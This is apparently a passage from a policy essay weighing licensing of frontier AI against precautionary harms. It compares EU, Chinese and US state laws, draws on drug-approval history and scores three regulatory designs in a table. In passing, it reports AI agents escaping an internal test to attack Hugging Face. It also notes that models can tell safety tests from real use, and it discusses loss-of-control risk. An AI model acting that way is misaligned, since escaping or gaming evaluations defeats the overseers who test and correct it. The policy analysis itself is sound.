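China already has something close to prior approval. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies whose services could sway public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering them to the public. None of the main European or American laws on advanced AI requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. Of these, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to supervising developers. A company whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but only after a problem comes to light. OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face to European regulators, according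 to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Three American states have their own laws. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for handling severe risks) and to report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Developers must also register in New York, but registering doesn't involve asking permission. Illinois's SB 315, of 2026, is the third. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

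President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and released it broadly only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute, public criteria or a right of appeal.

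### Harms that licensing itself may cause

Licensing could reduce the number of firms, because an application takes a similar amount of work for any company and so burdens small ones more. After Congress required proof in 1962 that new drugs worked, the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half, as the economist Sam Peltzman showed in 1973. The number also fell in Britain in those years, so the law probably explains only part of the fall. Only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the AI frontier anyway. A licence would matter more to companies just below them, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover many of those.

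**Political control.** An official who can refuse a licence can also punish critics and reward friends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets one party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other, or holds back a model that competes with a company he has invested in. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, finds something close to this in the order against Fable. The order came after another company reported a way around Fable's safeguards, but OpenAI had a model with similar abilities and received no such order. At the extreme, a government that decided who could have the strongest AI might keep it for itself and become impossible to remove.

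Steel's test counts only the harms a measure adds, and American officials already exercise arbitrary power over AI developers without a licensing law. A licensing statute could reduce that power if it set public criteria and allowed appeals to a court, but would increase it if it let a secretary define "advanced AI" and grant charters with little review.

Regulators often come to serve the companies they regulate (regulatory capture), especially when those companies have most of the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules is much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who should do the assessments. Private auditors have a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have the government license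 auditors rather than developers, and Sexton warns that auditors paid by the labs they examine could become rubber stamps.

A company could avoid licensing by training its model in a country without licences or keeping it just below the threshold. People could also build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and no regulator can recall. Chinese companies already publish strong ones. The Sanders bill calls for international agreements to deal with this, but American licensing would take effect even without them.

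A weak licensing test may convince people that a dangerous model is safe, while a slow one keeps useful models from people who need them. Drug regulators have decades of experience with both problems.

### Evidence from drug approval

In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved it. Within a few years British doctors found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Similar drugs without these effects did save the lives of heart attack survivors, but the FDA approved the first of them for that purpose only in 1981. So American regulators protected patients from practolol, but they also let many people die whom the similar drugs could have saved.

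In a 1985 article in the libertarian *Cato Journal*, *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Dale Gieringer estimated both the harm and the benefit of strict American drug approval. By comparing American approval dates with foreign ones, he estimated that earlier approval would have saved 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade. He estimated that the stricter American rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade. The method is rough, as the width of the first range shows, because nobody knows how many patients would have taken each drug.

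A later study, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, used a change in the law. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated what companies and patients gained from earlier sales and converted the money into years of life, at an implied rate of $100,000 per year. The gain was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For the harm, they looked at drugs that came to market under the faster system and that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, these drugs caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. This is better evidence than the comparison between countries, though it infers the health gains from spending instead of counting patients who lived.

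The two studies don't show that medicine would be better off without approval. They compare slower approval with faster approval and leave out most of the dangerous drugs that companies never tried to sell because they expected a refusal. Thalidomide gives some idea of what a refusal can prevent. Starting in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up its application by asking for more data, while doctors in dozens of other countries prescribed it to pregnant women. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. At the West German rate, the United States would have had roughly 16,000 cases instead of the 17 known ones.

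The clearest evidence on weak tests comes from a randomised trial of two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. The FDA approved them in the 1980s because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors hoped they would prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given one of the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 given a placebo, so the drugs' effect on heartbeats was a bad guide to survival.

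An AI regulator may well face the same problem, since models have learned to distinguish safety tests from real use. It will also have less evidence, because researchers can count deaths among a few hundred volunteers in a drug trial, but nobody can run a trial of whether a model would permanently escape human control.

### The verdicts

The extinction version and the precedent version both call for restricting AI development, as they did for pauses. Whether they also recommend against licensing depends heavily on the design. The table compares the Sanders–Casar charter, with its opening pause, to two milder designs. Under *release vetting*, which Sexton proposes, a company may train models freely but must pass an official review before releasing one to the public. The table assumes a two-month legal deadline for the review. Under *standards with emergency orders*, which ARI proposes, companies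 need no prior approval, and the government can briefly halt a dangerous activity. Each cell gives the version under which the harm blocks the measure.

| Countervailing harm | Charter after a pause | Release vetting | Standards with emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival takes the lead | Both, if the pause lasts years | – | – |
| Delayed medicine | Precedent | Precedent, unless medical tools are exempt | – |
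| Political control | Extinction, if courts can't review refusals | – | – |
| False assurance | Extinction, if a licence replaces other checks | Extinction, if a licence replaces other checks | – |
| **Extinction version** | **Fail** | **Pass, if other checks stay** | **Pass** |
| **Precedent version** | **Fail** | **Pass, if medical tools are exempt** | **Pass** |

The charter fails mostly because of its opening pause, which could easily outlast the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones. Even without a pause, the lead depends on whether companies have to wait between models. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and each review takes two months. If it can train the next model during the review, every release comes two months late, but the company loses only two months of its lead in total. If it has to wait for approval before starting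 the next training run, it loses two months with every model, or six months after three models. Release vetting allows the first arrangement, and so can a licence to train if companies may apply well before they are ready to start.

Slow drug approval is a closer precedent for licensing than for a pause, because reviewing a finished model delays something that already exists, as FDA review did. The resemblance is weaker if the review takes weeks and patients don't depend on the model directly. So a deadline and an exemption for narrow medical tools are probably enough for release vetting to pass the precedent version of the test. Without a deadline, it could fail. Sexton points out that AI companies release models every few months, while the FDA can take years.

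The deaths in the heartbeat trial suggest that licensing can give false assurance, but they don't count fully against it. If the United States had never required approval, companies could still have sold the same drugs. Licensing is responsible only for the extra patients who took them because doctors trusted the FDA, and nobody knows how many there were.

False assurance is harder to dismiss under the extinction version. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training on their own judgement. A licensed company under pressure from rivals might plausibly treat the government's approval as a reason to go ahead, and its model might be the one that escapes. But the licence adds danger only where the company would otherwise have been more careful, and lawmakers can limit that by keeping companies liable for harm and requiring them to go on monitoring licensed models. The added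 danger may then be small enough to ignore, like a small loss of lead, though this is the least secure verdict in the table.

### Passing the test without preventing the harm

Most of the countervailing harms happen because officials stop or delay somebody. A milder measure does this less often, so it passes more easily, but it may also fail to stop the developer who causes the catastrophe. Steel's requirement doesn't cover that failure, because it applies only to harms the precaution itself causes.

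ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a mild but serious measure. It would cover companies that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would have to publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum standards on five kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Government examiners would supervise them continuously, as the Federal Reserve does the largest banks. Senior officials could immediately halt training, internal use or release, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

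Anthropic has pitched a narrower bill to members of Congress. Under it, a judge could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

Probably none of these measures would have prevented the July attack, the harm that triggers the precedent version. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a rule about public releases wouldn't have applied. ARI's plan covers internal use, but OpenAI didn't work out that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack ended, so an emergency order would have come too late. Examiners might have spotted the weak test environment beforehand, though OpenAI's staff didn't. The attack probably wouldn't have met Anthropic's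 damage threshold.

A measure can also stop working without anyone changing it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. ARI recognises this and wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly.

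The two versions exclude some useless measures, because they call for stopping or *significantly* restricting AI development. Neither version recommends a warning label on chatbots, even though a label would cause no serious harm. But a measure can restrict companies a great deal and still protect nobody, for example if officials spend months reviewing the wrong models.

Efficiency could make this worse, because the least costly measure that passes is often the one that protects people least. Steel presumably means officials to compare measures that protect people about equally well. Following his advice to start from a safety target, an official could set the target, drop every measure she doesn't expect to meet it, and then compare the costs of the rest.

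To follow that procedure, she needs evidence that a licence prevents harm, not only that applicants pass its tests. Much of this evidence would probably have to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body with a budget of $15 million a year. Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million.
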